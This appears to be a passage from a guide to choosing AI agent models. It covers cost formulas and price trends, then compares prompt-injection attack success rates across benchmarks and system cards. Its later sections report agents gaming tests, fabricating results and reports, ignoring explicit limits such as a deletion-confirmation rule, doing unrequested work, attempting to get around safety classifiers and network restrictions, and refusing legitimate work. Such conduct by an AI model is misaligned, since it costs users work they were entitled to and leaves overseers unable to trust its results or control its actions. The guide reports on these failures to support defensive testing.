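The two models cost the same overall when each failure costs about $4.17, which is the difference in their cost divided by the difference in their success rate ($0.50 ÷ 0.12). If an employee's time costs $60 an hour, this is a little over four minutes of work. The cheap model is better for labeling documents, because someone can correct a wrong label in a few seconds. A developer could easily spend half an hour on a failed bug fix, so the expensive model is better for that job.

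The break-even point is only as precise as the success rates. If the deployer had tested each model on 200 cases and the two models' failures were unrelated, the 12-point difference would have a margin of error of about 7 points. The break-even point could then be anywhere from $2.70 to $9.40. A deployer whose repairs cost $1 or $20 can choose with some confidence, but one whose repairs cost $5 needs a larger test to decide.

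Another way to deal with a failure is to let the agent try again. Solovey (2026), who runs the cloud company DoiT, calculates the cost of a solved task as *c* ÷ *p*, which gives $0.65 for the expensive model and $0.125 for the cheap one. The formula assumes that checking each attempt is free and reliable, and that the agent can solve every task if it keeps trying. In the office tests described earlier, Opus 5 attempted each task 20 times and never solved 21% of them.

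Suppose the cheap model can never solve 10% of the tasks and solves the others eight times in nine, which still gives 80% overall. One retry after each failure leaves 11% of the tasks unsolved, compared with 4% if every attempt had an independent 80% chance of success. The expected cost per task is then about $0.12 + 0.11*r*, where *r* is the cost of repairing a failure. A single attempt by the expensive model is cheaper if a repair costs more than about $15. Retrying makes the cheap model more competitive, but only on tasks where a failed attempt does no damage, which excludes issuing refunds.

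### Errors that nobody notices

Some failures get past every check. The formula then needs three more values. Let *k* be the cost of checking each task, *d* the share of failures that the check catches, and *L* the average loss from a failure that it misses. The expected cost becomes

*c* + *k* + (1 − *p*) × [*dr* + (1 − *d*)*L*].

Suppose repair costs $2, an automatic check that costs almost nothing catches 90% of failures, and each missed error loses $100. The average failure then costs 0.9 × $2 + 0.1 × $100 = $11.80. The expensive model costs $1.54 per task and the cheap one $2.46. If the check caught every failure, they would cost $0.76 and $0.50, so missing 10% of failures is enough to reverse the choice. The missed errors also leave 0.8% of tasks wrong with the expensive model and 2% with the cheap one, so the cost per correctly completed task is slightly higher, at $1.56 and $2.51.

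The deployer could also improve the check. If a person spent 30 seconds checking each result, at $0.50 each, and caught all the remaining errors, the expensive model would cost $1.26 per task and the cheap one $1.00. The cheap model again costs less because a good check saves more money when there are more errors to catch. Reviewers miss errors, especially when most results are correct, so a deployer should not assume that they catch everything.

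A check may catch a larger share of one model's failures than another's. If the expensive model's mistakes were more convincing and the automatic check caught only 70% of them, that model would cost $3.11 per task, compared with $2.46 for the cheap one. A model that hedges and passes doubtful cases to a person has a lower success rate, but its failures are visible. The most expensive set-up in the invoice study may have done this.

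A deployer can estimate *d* by having experts review a random sample of the results that passed the check. If the check has stopped 45 failures in 1,000 tasks and the review suggests that 5 more got through, *d* is 0.9. The loss *L* is harder to estimate because a few errors can cause most of the damage. The deployer needs to treat losses from attacks separately, because an attacker will look for the errors that a check misses.

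### How fast prices are falling

A deployer might accept a high cost now, expecting prices to fall soon. Researchers disagree about how fast prices are falling, largely because they measure different things.

One approach fixes a level of performance and looks for the cheapest way to reach it. METR (2026) defines this as the lowest spending at which an agent achieves a target score, and notes that the figure doesn't exist for an agent that can never achieve the score. Epoch AI used the approach in September 2026 in *The Plunging Price of Thought*, by Emberson and Roodman, and estimated that the price fell 13-fold a year, or about 47% a quarter. According to *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, an article on the Portuguese technology site Pplware, they calculated the cost since 2023 of reaching each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, counting the tokens each model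 used as well as the price per token.

In early 2025, a model that answered 81.25% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same level for $0.0004 a question. Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* puts the average fall at 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter after two years. Epoch AI had earlier attributed the falling cost of the same ability to smaller models matching larger ones, more efficient computation, and models needing fewer tokens to reach an answer.

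Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. This estimate covers only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. When they included all models, the fall was little more than half as large. They also found that the cost of running the newest frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because these models are larger and reason at greater length. A company that always buys the most capable model may therefore see its bill rise while the price of any fixed ability falls.

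*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measured list prices across the whole market and found that, after adjusting for capability, the price per token fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with an uncertainty range of 10% to 59%. Prices showed no clear fall in the last seven months of that period. Almost all the change came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price. The list prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year, so deployers who never switch models get little of the benefit.

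Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, using the number of tokens each model needed for a fixed set of tests. He could not establish that this price had fallen, because all twelve of his margins of error included zero. This is weak evidence that prices per task have stopped falling, since his token counts come from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which he applied to all earlier months, and he covers only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Epoch's data. He acknowledges that he cannot test Epoch's estimate.

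There is good evidence that the lowest price for a fixed test score has fallen, but the exact rate is uncertain. Whether agents' costs have fallen as fast is much less certain. Four of Epoch's five benchmarks consist of mathematics problems or puzzles and the fifth consists of science questions, so none resembles a long task with tools. Gundlach and colleagues included SWE-bench Verified, which is closer to an agent's work, but had only 21 prices for it and a wide margin of error. Zhu's prices are based on three input tokens per output token and no caching, while the 40-step agent uses 98 input tokens per output token and reads most of them from a cache.

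Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared the cost of agents with the cost of human work. It found that when agents succeeded, their cost relative to a human's was no higher on longer tasks, and that progress was just as fast under a spending limit. But the organisation warns that agents fail most long tasks and may succeed only on the cheaper ones. The result therefore doesn't show what a company would pay to have all its long tasks completed.

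Cheaper tokens could favour the more expensive model. If both models in the repair example became ten times cheaper, they would cost $0.06 and $0.01 a run. With the same success rates, the break-even repair cost would fall from $4.17 to about $0.42, or 25 seconds of an employee's time. Almost any task that a person has to put right would cost more than that to repair, so the more expensive model would usually cost less overall.

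## Comparing how well models resist prompt injection

The cost formulas leave out losses from attacks. To compare models on these losses, a deployer needs to know how often attacks on each model succeed. Few companies can collect thousands of strong attacks themselves, so most have to rely on published success rates.

Those rates depend heavily on the test. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, provided the attacks for three measurements of Claude Opus 4.5. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time in a public competition, and 2.5% of the time when the researchers reran attacks that had already worked on at least one model. On another Gray Swan benchmark, a single very strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists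 prompt injections better than rivals*.

Even so, the tests all show that some providers' models resist attacks many times better than others', and that a model's tier is an unreliable guide to its resistance.

### The b3 benchmark

Bazinska and colleagues built the b3 benchmark to compare base models without running complete agents. They froze ten applications at the moment an attack reaches the model. Each frozen state contains the full context, a place for the attacker's text, and a rule that scores the model's output from 0 to 1 by how close it comes to the attacker's goal. Each application has three versions, which makes 30 test situations. One version has a brief system prompt, another has a stricter prompt and usually more harmless data, and in the third the same model also judges whether an attack is under way.

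The attacks came from an online game in which 947 people each attacked one of seven models. They produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. The researchers reran the successful ones on all seven models and kept the 21 strongest for each application, 210 in total. To test a model, they run each attack five times on all three versions of its application, which gives 10 × 3 × 21 × 5 = 3,150 scores. The vulnerability score *V* is their average:

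*V* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₃₁₅₀) ÷ 3,150.

A lower score is better. A model could score 0.34 by failing completely on about a third of the attacks or partly on all of them, so the score is not the percentage of attacks that succeed. It also combines results for instructions hidden in documents with results for attacks that a user types directly, such as attempts to extract the system prompt.

The researchers tested 34 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning ranked as the most secure overall, followed by Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning and Haiku 4.5 without it. With reasoning off, larger models in a family were no more secure than smaller ones, and some were less secure. With reasoning on, size helped a little, mainly between the smallest models and the next size up. The ranking also changed with the type of attack, so the overall score may not identify the best model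 for a particular agent.

b3 does not measure utility, so a model that refuses too many legitimate requests could still score well. It also tests only one step at a time. And because the attacks had to work on seven older models, a newer model's score measures its resistance to attacks that nobody had adapted to it. The ranking stayed much the same when the researchers selected attacks in other ways, although the quality of the attacks made more difference than any other choice they examined.

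### The Gray Swan competition

OpenClaw cites this competition in its advice on choosing models. Over two main rounds, 464 people attacked 13 models in 37 scenarios. Each scenario had a user's request, one place where an attacker could add text, and a harmful action related to the task, such as marking an urgent email as read. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. The interface hid the models' names so that nobody could favour or avoid a provider.

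Participants could try an attack as often as they liked before submitting it to the judges. They made 271,588 attempts and 67,634 submissions, and 8,648 submissions succeeded. The published rates are successes divided by attempts, which gives 3.2% overall. Dividing by submissions would give 12.8%.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and hid it, which lowers the published rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts but hid it in only about half of those, so its published rate is 8.5%. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 carried it out in 1–3% of attempts. For an agent that issues refunds, how often it carries out the action is more relevant than the published rate, since the money is gone even if the agent mentions the payment afterwards.

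At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that call tools (4.8% of the time) than against agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard (3.1%) or coding agents (2.5%).

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because real attackers rarely see an agent's conversation. The bound assumes that real attackers are no better than the competition's participants. OpenAI later ran an automated attacker, GPT-Red, against GPT-5.1 in a copy of the competition. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. These figures depend on how many tries each side gets, but a gap that large suggests that competitions with human attackers can understate the risk from well-equipped ones.

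The competition had other weaknesses. Participants chose their own targets, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. The researchers also ran each attack only once per model, although the same attack can fail the second time.

### One attempt and many attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 therefore reports the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. It uses a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on many models.

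| Model | At least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time against Sol and 0.2% against Opus 5. If every attempt against Sol had the same independent chance of success, the pass@*k* formula would give the attacker a probability of 1 − 0.969¹⁵, or about 38%, of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts. The reported figure is 20.0%. The same gap appears in other results.

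| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier benchmark) | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier benchmark) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The gap implies that successes cluster in certain scenarios. Suppose each attempt against Sol has a 14% chance of success in 22% of scenarios and no chance in the rest. In a random scenario, a single attempt then succeeds 0.22 × 0.14 ≈ 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeds 0.22 × (1 − 0.86¹⁵) ≈ 20% of the time. Real scenarios won't divide so neatly, but the same statistical model, fitted to the attack success rates against Opus 4.5 at one and ten attempts, predicts 61% at 100 attempts, close to the reported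 63%.

If most successful attacks come from a few kinds of task, a deployer can look for those tasks in its own tests and restrict what the agent may do in them.

The relevant rate depends on the attacker. An attacker determined to break into one company will keep attacking the same agent, so the rate after many attempts is more relevant. If an attacker plants the same text on thousands of web pages, it reaches an agent doing a different task each time, so the single-attempt rate applies. Out of 10,000 attacks as strong as those in the benchmark, about 20 would succeed against Opus 5 and about 310 against Sol.

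The formula assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failure, so an attacker who improves with each attempt could do better than 38%.

### Results by type of work

Anthropic also tested its models on coding, operating a computer through its screen, and browsing. In the table, the percentage is the share of all attempts that succeeded, and the second figure is the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All results are for models with thinking on and without safeguards.

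| Model | Coding (40 scenarios, 200 attempts each) | Computer use (14 scenarios, 200 attempts each) | Browser (129 scenarios, 10 attempts each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31%, 7 scenarios | 2.25%, 4 scenarios | 0.93%, 9 scenarios |
| Opus 5 | 0.56%, 13 scenarios | 0.54%, 1 scenario | 3.70%, 11 scenarios |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45%, 8 scenarios | 0.82%, 4 scenarios | 29.7%, 71 scenarios |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03%, 23 scenarios | 7.14%, 7 scenarios | 31.5%, 81 scenarios |

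The browser results are the clearest case of a mid-tier model resisting attacks better than a more capable one from the same provider. Attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded about 32 times as often as attacks on Sonnet 5, and they succeeded in 71 scenarios (55%) compared with 9 (7%). This difference in scenarios cannot plausibly be chance.

Opus 5's attack success rate is four times Sonnet 5's when measured per attempt, but the two are almost level when measured per scenario. At least one attempt succeeded in 11 of 129 scenarios against Opus 5 and in 9 against Sonnet 5, a difference that could easily be chance. About 48 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, or about four in each scenario where any did, compared with only 12 against Sonnet 5, usually one per scenario. Both models are vulnerable in only a few scenarios, but in those scenarios an attacker can succeed repeatedly against Opus 5 and only occasionally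 against Sonnet 5.

Sonnet 5 loses its lead in computer use, where attacks succeed against it more often per attempt than against the other two newer models. But the test had only 14 scenarios, so the difference between one vulnerable scenario and four is weak evidence. The risk for Opus 4.6, an older model, also depended heavily on the type of work, and its coding result would have been a poor guide to its safety on a desktop. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface with thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

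### Where the attacks came from

A fixed set of known attacks becomes easier to resist with each generation of models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a test in which known attacks arrive through connected services. GPT-5.1 scored 0.649 on it and Sol scored a perfect 1.000, but 20.0% of 15-attempt attacks succeeded against Sol in the Gray Swan benchmark. OpenAI has since stopped using the test because recent models all do too well on it.

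Attacks also work best on the models people developed them against, and they transfer better from strong models to weak ones than the reverse. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on every model. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time against other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never succeeded against Opus 4.5. A benchmark made up mostly of attacks developed against weak models will therefore make strong models look better than they are.

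Opus 4.5's rate of 2.5% in these reruns corresponds to about 67 successes. At least half of the 44 attacks that had originally succeeded against it worked again, so these attacks, which make up less than 2% of the set, account for at least about a third of its failures. Its rate would have been lower without them. In the newer benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the models that people attacked to build the set, so Anthropic warns that its result is not comparable with the others.

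An adaptive attacker changes its approach in response to the model, which makes the test harder. But tests described as adaptive can still have some of the same problems. For its coding test, Anthropic used an automated attacker from Gray Swan that had practised on an earlier set of models, then used what it had learned against the new ones. If the earlier set included Opus 4.8, the fall from 7.03% to 0.56% is partly because the attacker was better prepared for the old model. In the computer-use test, the attacker practised directly on the test cases.

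Training against an attacker raises a similar question. OpenAI trained Astra using an automated attacker of the GPT-Red type (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). In OpenAI's own tests with GPT-Red, the success rate of hidden instructions fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra, an 18-fold improvement. On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan, the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, about a threefold improvement.

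Some of that difference comes from the number of attempts measured, since rates after 15 attempts are closer together than rates after one. Sol's rate is about 15 times Opus 5's after one attempt, but 10 times after 15. The rest is probably because Astra was trained against attacks like those in OpenAI's test but not against those used by Gray Swan's participants. Deployers therefore have reason to give more weight to Gray Swan's outside result.

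Astra's 8.5% is not directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0% either, because OpenAI's figures include newer attacks from April. Those attacks raised Sol's rate from 20.0% to 27.0%. If they raised Astra's rate in the same proportion, its rate on the older set would be about 6%, roughly three times that of Opus 5. This estimate is rough because the newer attacks may not affect all models equally.

### Safeguards and the choice of tester

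Published rates may be for a model alone or for a model with safeguards. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic tested its own models without safeguards but tested rivals through their public interfaces, which may include safeguards. Astra's 8.5% rate is for a version with safeguards on. These differences put Claude at a disadvantage, so they cannot explain its lead.

The most widely reported figure for Opus 5 includes safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios, but that result required Anthropic's strictest protection, which scans incoming content and blocks suspicious actions. Without it, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios. Even with it, the result is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3% of scenarios (3 divided by 129). A company that builds its own scaffold should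 plan on the figures without safeguards unless it has equivalent protection.

Readers may also distrust a provider that publishes its rivals' results. OpenAI's own card gives Sol a worse figure (27.0%) than Anthropic's does (20.0%), though on a harder set of attacks. Gray Swan supplied the attacks for both, but it is not fully independent of the providers, since Anthropic proposed the original competition and AI companies helped sponsor it. Gray Swan also gives each participating provider the attacks that succeeded against that provider's models. The provider can use them to make its next model safer, but that model may then do better on similar tests than against attackers with different ideas.

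### Does a more capable model resist better?

Bazinska and colleagues found a clear link between capability and security in b3, measuring capability with an index of how well models perform as agents. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science. The correlation of −0.31 was in the expected direction but could be due to chance (*p* = 0.3).

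These findings conflict less than they seem to. With only 13 models in the competition, the correlation of −0.31 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.74 to +0.29, so a strong link is still possible. b3 covered more models, including some very weak ones, and a wide range of ability makes a link easier to detect. The two studies also measured capability differently, and recognising an attack depends more on skill at using tools and following instructions than on knowledge of physics.

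A correlation between capability and resistance across many models doesn't prove that capability causes resistance, because newer models tend to be more capable and have also had more training against attacks. Comparing models of the same generation avoids some of this problem, but the results are inconsistent. For example, three tests ranked the three tiers of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family in three different orders.

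| Test | Sol (highest tier) | Terra | Luna (lowest tier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan attacks, success within 15 attempts (lower is better) | 20.0% | 30.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-Red, success per attempt (lower is better) | 3.77% | 3.32% | 2.94% |
| Fixed attacks through search and function calls, score (higher is better) | 0.910 | 0.946 | 0.897 |

The GPT-Red figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The highest tier is the safest against attacks that people devised but the least safe against OpenAI's automated attacker, so price alone doesn't predict the results in all three rows. The differences in the first row are much larger, so a deployer choosing between these three models has more reason to worry about Luna than about Sol.

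Claude models are just as inconsistent. Higher-tier models were more resistant in the competition, but Haiku 4.5 ranked ahead of Sonnet 4.5 in b3. On the newer Gray Swan benchmark, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 both did better than Sonnet 5, but Mythos 5 did far worse in the browser.

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training affect its resistance more than its raw capability does. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The change from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 also supports this. With thinking turned off, the success rate of coding attacks fell from 17.44% to 0.41%, a far larger drop than an ordinary gain in capability would suggest. Mythos 5 may have done poorly in the browser tests because it had less training against that kind of attack, but the rates alone are not enough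 to establish this.

### Does reasoning help?

In b3, turning on reasoning made most models more secure. The exceptions were two of the smallest, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 nano, perhaps because a model needs a certain size before its reasoning is good enough to help. Bazinska and colleagues note that their result contradicts the conclusions of an earlier public competition. In Gray Swan's reruns, attacks succeeded 35% of the time against Kimi K2 without thinking and 30% against the thinking version, which modestly supports b3's result.

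Anthropic's results show how much the effect can vary, even for one model. These are rates per attempt, without safeguards.

| Model and type of work | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 17.44% |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 7.14% | 6.21% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 17.8% |
| Sonnet 5, coding | 0.31% | 0.29% |
| Sonnet 5, computer use | 2.25% | 6.04% |
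| Sonnet 5, browser | 0.93% | 1.01% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 0.41% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 0.39% |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 4.30% |

Thinking cut the success rate of coding attacks on Opus 4.8 by more than half but nearly doubled the success rate of browser attacks. Both effects are too large to be due to chance. Browser attacks succeeded in 81 scenarios with thinking and 60 without. For Opus 5, thinking made little difference in any setting.

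Both effects have plausible explanations. A model that thinks before acting may notice that an instruction did not come from its user, but an attack can also influence the thinking. In the competition, the most successful type of attack imitated the model's own reasoning. Most of the models had thinking turned off, though, so this result may not apply to models that think. b3 limited thinking to 2,048 tokens or medium effort, so it did not measure what happens at the highest settings.

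Because the results are mixed, deployers should choose a reasoning effort level based on task success and cost, then measure the agent's resistance to prompt injection at that level. They should not raise reasoning effort just to make an agent more secure.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models have generally resisted attacks less well than closed models. Closed models took the top places in b3. The best open-weight model, Kimi K2 Thinking, had a vulnerability score of 0.34, which was still better than that of GPT-5.1 without reasoning. Bazinska and colleagues note that the comparison favours closed models, because a provider's interface usually adds safeguards, while the open-weight models ran without any.

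The competition avoided some of this problem by asking providers to turn their safeguards off. Claude and GPT models still had much lower attack success rates than the open-weight models, including SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained specifically to resist prompt injection. But a closed model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the worst result. The providers with the best results have invested heavily in training against attacks and have so far kept those models closed, but open weights do not in themselves make a model vulnerable.

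CAISI found a larger gap when it evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using the American frontier models CAISI tested. That evaluation is more than a year old, and open-weight models have changed a great deal since.

More recent figures suggest that the groups now overlap. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* lists results from May 2026 on the LivePI benchmark. Attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, 16.6% against the open-weight Kimi K2.5, 27.2% against GPT-5.3-Codex, 27.8% against the open-weight GLM-5 and 29.6% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Wizwand collects scores from other sources and does not explain how many attempts each figure allows, so these results make Kimi worth testing but are not enough grounds to trust it.

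### Matching the evidence to the agent

The refund agent's main attackers type into the chat, so the retailer needs success rates for direct attacks rather than for instructions hidden in documents. OpenAI reports direct attacks separately. According to TechRepublic, GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time. OpenAI says Astra resists 99.99% of direct attacks, which means 0.01% succeed. Both figures come from OpenAI's own attacker and scenarios. Neither covers a customer who lies about an order without giving the model any improper instruction, so the retailer has to include that case in its private test.

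For the coding agent, the company should compare models' coding results over as many attempts as an attacker is likely to make. An attacker who wants this company's access keys can plant text in many packages and bug reports over several months, so the number of scenarios in which any attack succeeded matters as well as the success rate per attempt. If the agent also browses documentation, the browser results matter too, and they would count heavily against a model like Mythos 5.

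Each of these rates applies to a particular version of a model. In reruns of the same attacks, the success rate fell from 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 16% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 4 or Opus 5.5 could be more or less resistant than its predecessor. Different versions can also share a name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes an updated Sol for ChatGPT, while Codex continued to use the July version under the same name.

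A deployer that runs its own attacks should use the number of scenarios, not attempts, as its sample size. With 40 scenarios, it could detect a gap like the one between Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 in the browser, but it would need at least about 160 to distinguish a model that attacks succeed against in 5% of scenarios from one where they succeed in 10%.

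## Checking how a model behaves when nobody is attacking it

A model can resist every hidden instruction and still delete the wrong records or report a repair it never made. To find such failures, the deployer needs tests in which every email and user request is legitimate.

### Five failures and how to test for them

| Failure | Sign in the logs | Test before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Acting beyond the request | changes to files or records that the task did not call for | ask how a piece of code works when it contains an obvious bug, and check that no file changes |
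| Ignoring an explicit limit | a forbidden action, or one that needs approval with no approval before it | set tasks where a rule blocks the quickest route, and count stopping or asking as success |
| Gaming the success check | edits to the tests, or work that passes the visible tests and fails others | keep some checks where the agent cannot read them, and include tasks with no solution |
| Reporting work it did not do | a closing message that mentions a step with no matching tool call | make a tool fail, and see whether the agent's report mentions it |
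| Refusing legitimate work | a run that ends with no action, or with only part of the task done | use permitted requests that resemble forbidden ones |

The retailer's private test of its refund agent already catches unrequested refunds, because it checks the final payment records. To find false reports, the retailer has to compare the agent's messages with its tool calls. It could disconnect the order database in some test conversations and count how often the agent still quotes a delivery date.

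Tasks with no solution are especially useful, because an agent that can finish a task by permitted means doesn't need to break the rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a cybersecurity task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and its attempts to reach AISI's own systems set off a security alert but did no damage. Agents in ordinary use also get impossible tasks, such as refunding an order that isn't in the database.

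Asking the agent afterwards whether it broke a rule is unreliable. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI therefore had another language model read the full record of each run, and measured how many known cases this monitor missed. It treats the monitor's counts of cheating as lower bounds. A deployer can use the same method, with people reading a random sample of the runs the monitor did not flag.

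These tests should run on copies of the data, with accounts that cannot reach anyone outside the company. In 2026 AISI found that agents in one of its routine cybersecurity tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

### Extra work and ignored limits

Before releasing Claude Opus 5, Anthropic had other models put it through about 3,200 simulated sessions and score its behaviour. Opus 5 showed much less reckless tool use, which Anthropic defines as consequential actions that go beyond the request and could be hard to reverse. But it ignored explicit limits about as often as Opus 4.8, and slightly more often than Mythos 5. A deployer should score the two failures separately, since a model can improve on one without improving on the other.

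In one session, a system message required the user's fresh confirmation before any deletion. Opus 5 treated an earlier request to "clean up the batch" as confirmation and deleted 120 jobs. The user may well have wanted this, but a company that requires confirmation needs a model that asks for it. The company's test should include cases where the confirmation rule conflicts with what the user seems to want.

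Anthropic's scores depend on its choice of scenarios, so they are useful only for comparing models. The published comparison covers only Claude models, and another Claude model did the scoring, so it doesn't help in choosing between providers.

Anthropic also used automated summaries to review about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of Opus 5's training. The model often did more than the task required, especially in coding, where it added unrequested fixes, tests and files. In one episode, a user asked how a feature worked. The model noticed a bug in its own earlier work, considered offering to fix it, then fixed it and added six tests. In the episodes that reviewers read in full, the model always disclosed such additions, though sometimes only in part.

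In the coding agent, this habit mostly takes up the reviewer's time, but in the refund agent it could cost money. The frequency may be different in the finished model, and some outside users who tried early versions complained instead that Opus 5 did less than they asked.

More serious breaches were rare. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Opus 5, it found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model). The rate was similar for Mythos 5. The attempts were aimed at finishing the user's task, and Anthropic found no sign of an independent goal.

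Even a rate this low can matter for a busy agent. If the coding agent does 30 tasks a day with 40 steps each, it produces 1,200 completions. At 0.01%, it would make such an attempt about once every eight days. The true rate could be much lower, because Anthropic gives only an upper limit. It could also be higher, because other companies use the model differently and no monitor catches every attempt.

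### Cheating and false reports

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and could not reliably measure its ability because the model cheated so often. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested in the same scaffold.

METR was trying to measure Sol's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, expressed as the time a skilled person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated runs in which Sol cheated.

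| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

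A company deploying an agent can face the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose its coding agent passes the visible tests on 164 of 200 bugs, but tampered with the tests in 20 of those cases. The agent's success rate is 82% if the company counts these cases as successes, 80% if it leaves them out (144 of 180) and 72% if it counts them as failures. The company should use 72%, because those 20 bugs are still in the code.

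Cheating also makes failures more expensive. The agent failed on 56 bugs, but the automatic check caught only 36 of those failures. The tampering therefore lowers *d*, the share of failures that the check catches, from 1 to 0.64 in the cost formula.

METR believes the scaffold's prompts and the wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats. A model told to make the tests pass may tamper with them more often than one told to fix the bug and leave the tests alone. The company should run both models with the wording it plans to use.

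Switching to another model will not eliminate the problem. Every model in AISI's analysis tried to cheat in some of its runs, although the rates and methods varied widely.

The evidence on false reports is mixed. In the simulated sessions, Opus 5 was much better than recent Claude models at disclosing its own bad or lazy work, and it did about as well or better on other measures of whether it misled users. But the review of its training found many cases, mostly in mathematics, where it confidently stated an answer that its own reasoning did not support. In one case, it guessed the answer to a visual puzzle and presented the guess as the result of an analysis. People who tried early versions also complained of unsupported claims, some based on invented data.

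Such complaints don't establish a rate, but they come from real work rather than simulated sessions. A deployer should take them seriously if its agent's reports are hard to verify. An internal review also suggested that when Opus 5 directs other agents, it can repeat their claims to the user without checking them. Anthropic's simulated sessions barely covered that setup.

OpenAI's models have similar problems. In its description of GPT-5.6, quoted by R&D World, the company acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results."

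### Refusing legitimate work

A model that refuses too many legitimate requests may look safe in every other test. Anthropic tests coding agents for this with 61 permitted requests that could look suspicious, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities, and 61 malicious ones. It gave each model every request ten times, without the extra safeguards that may apply in normal use.

| Model | Completed permitted requests | Refused malicious requests |
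|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.82% | 89.00% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.82% | 89.42% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.64% | 90.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.55% | 92.37% |

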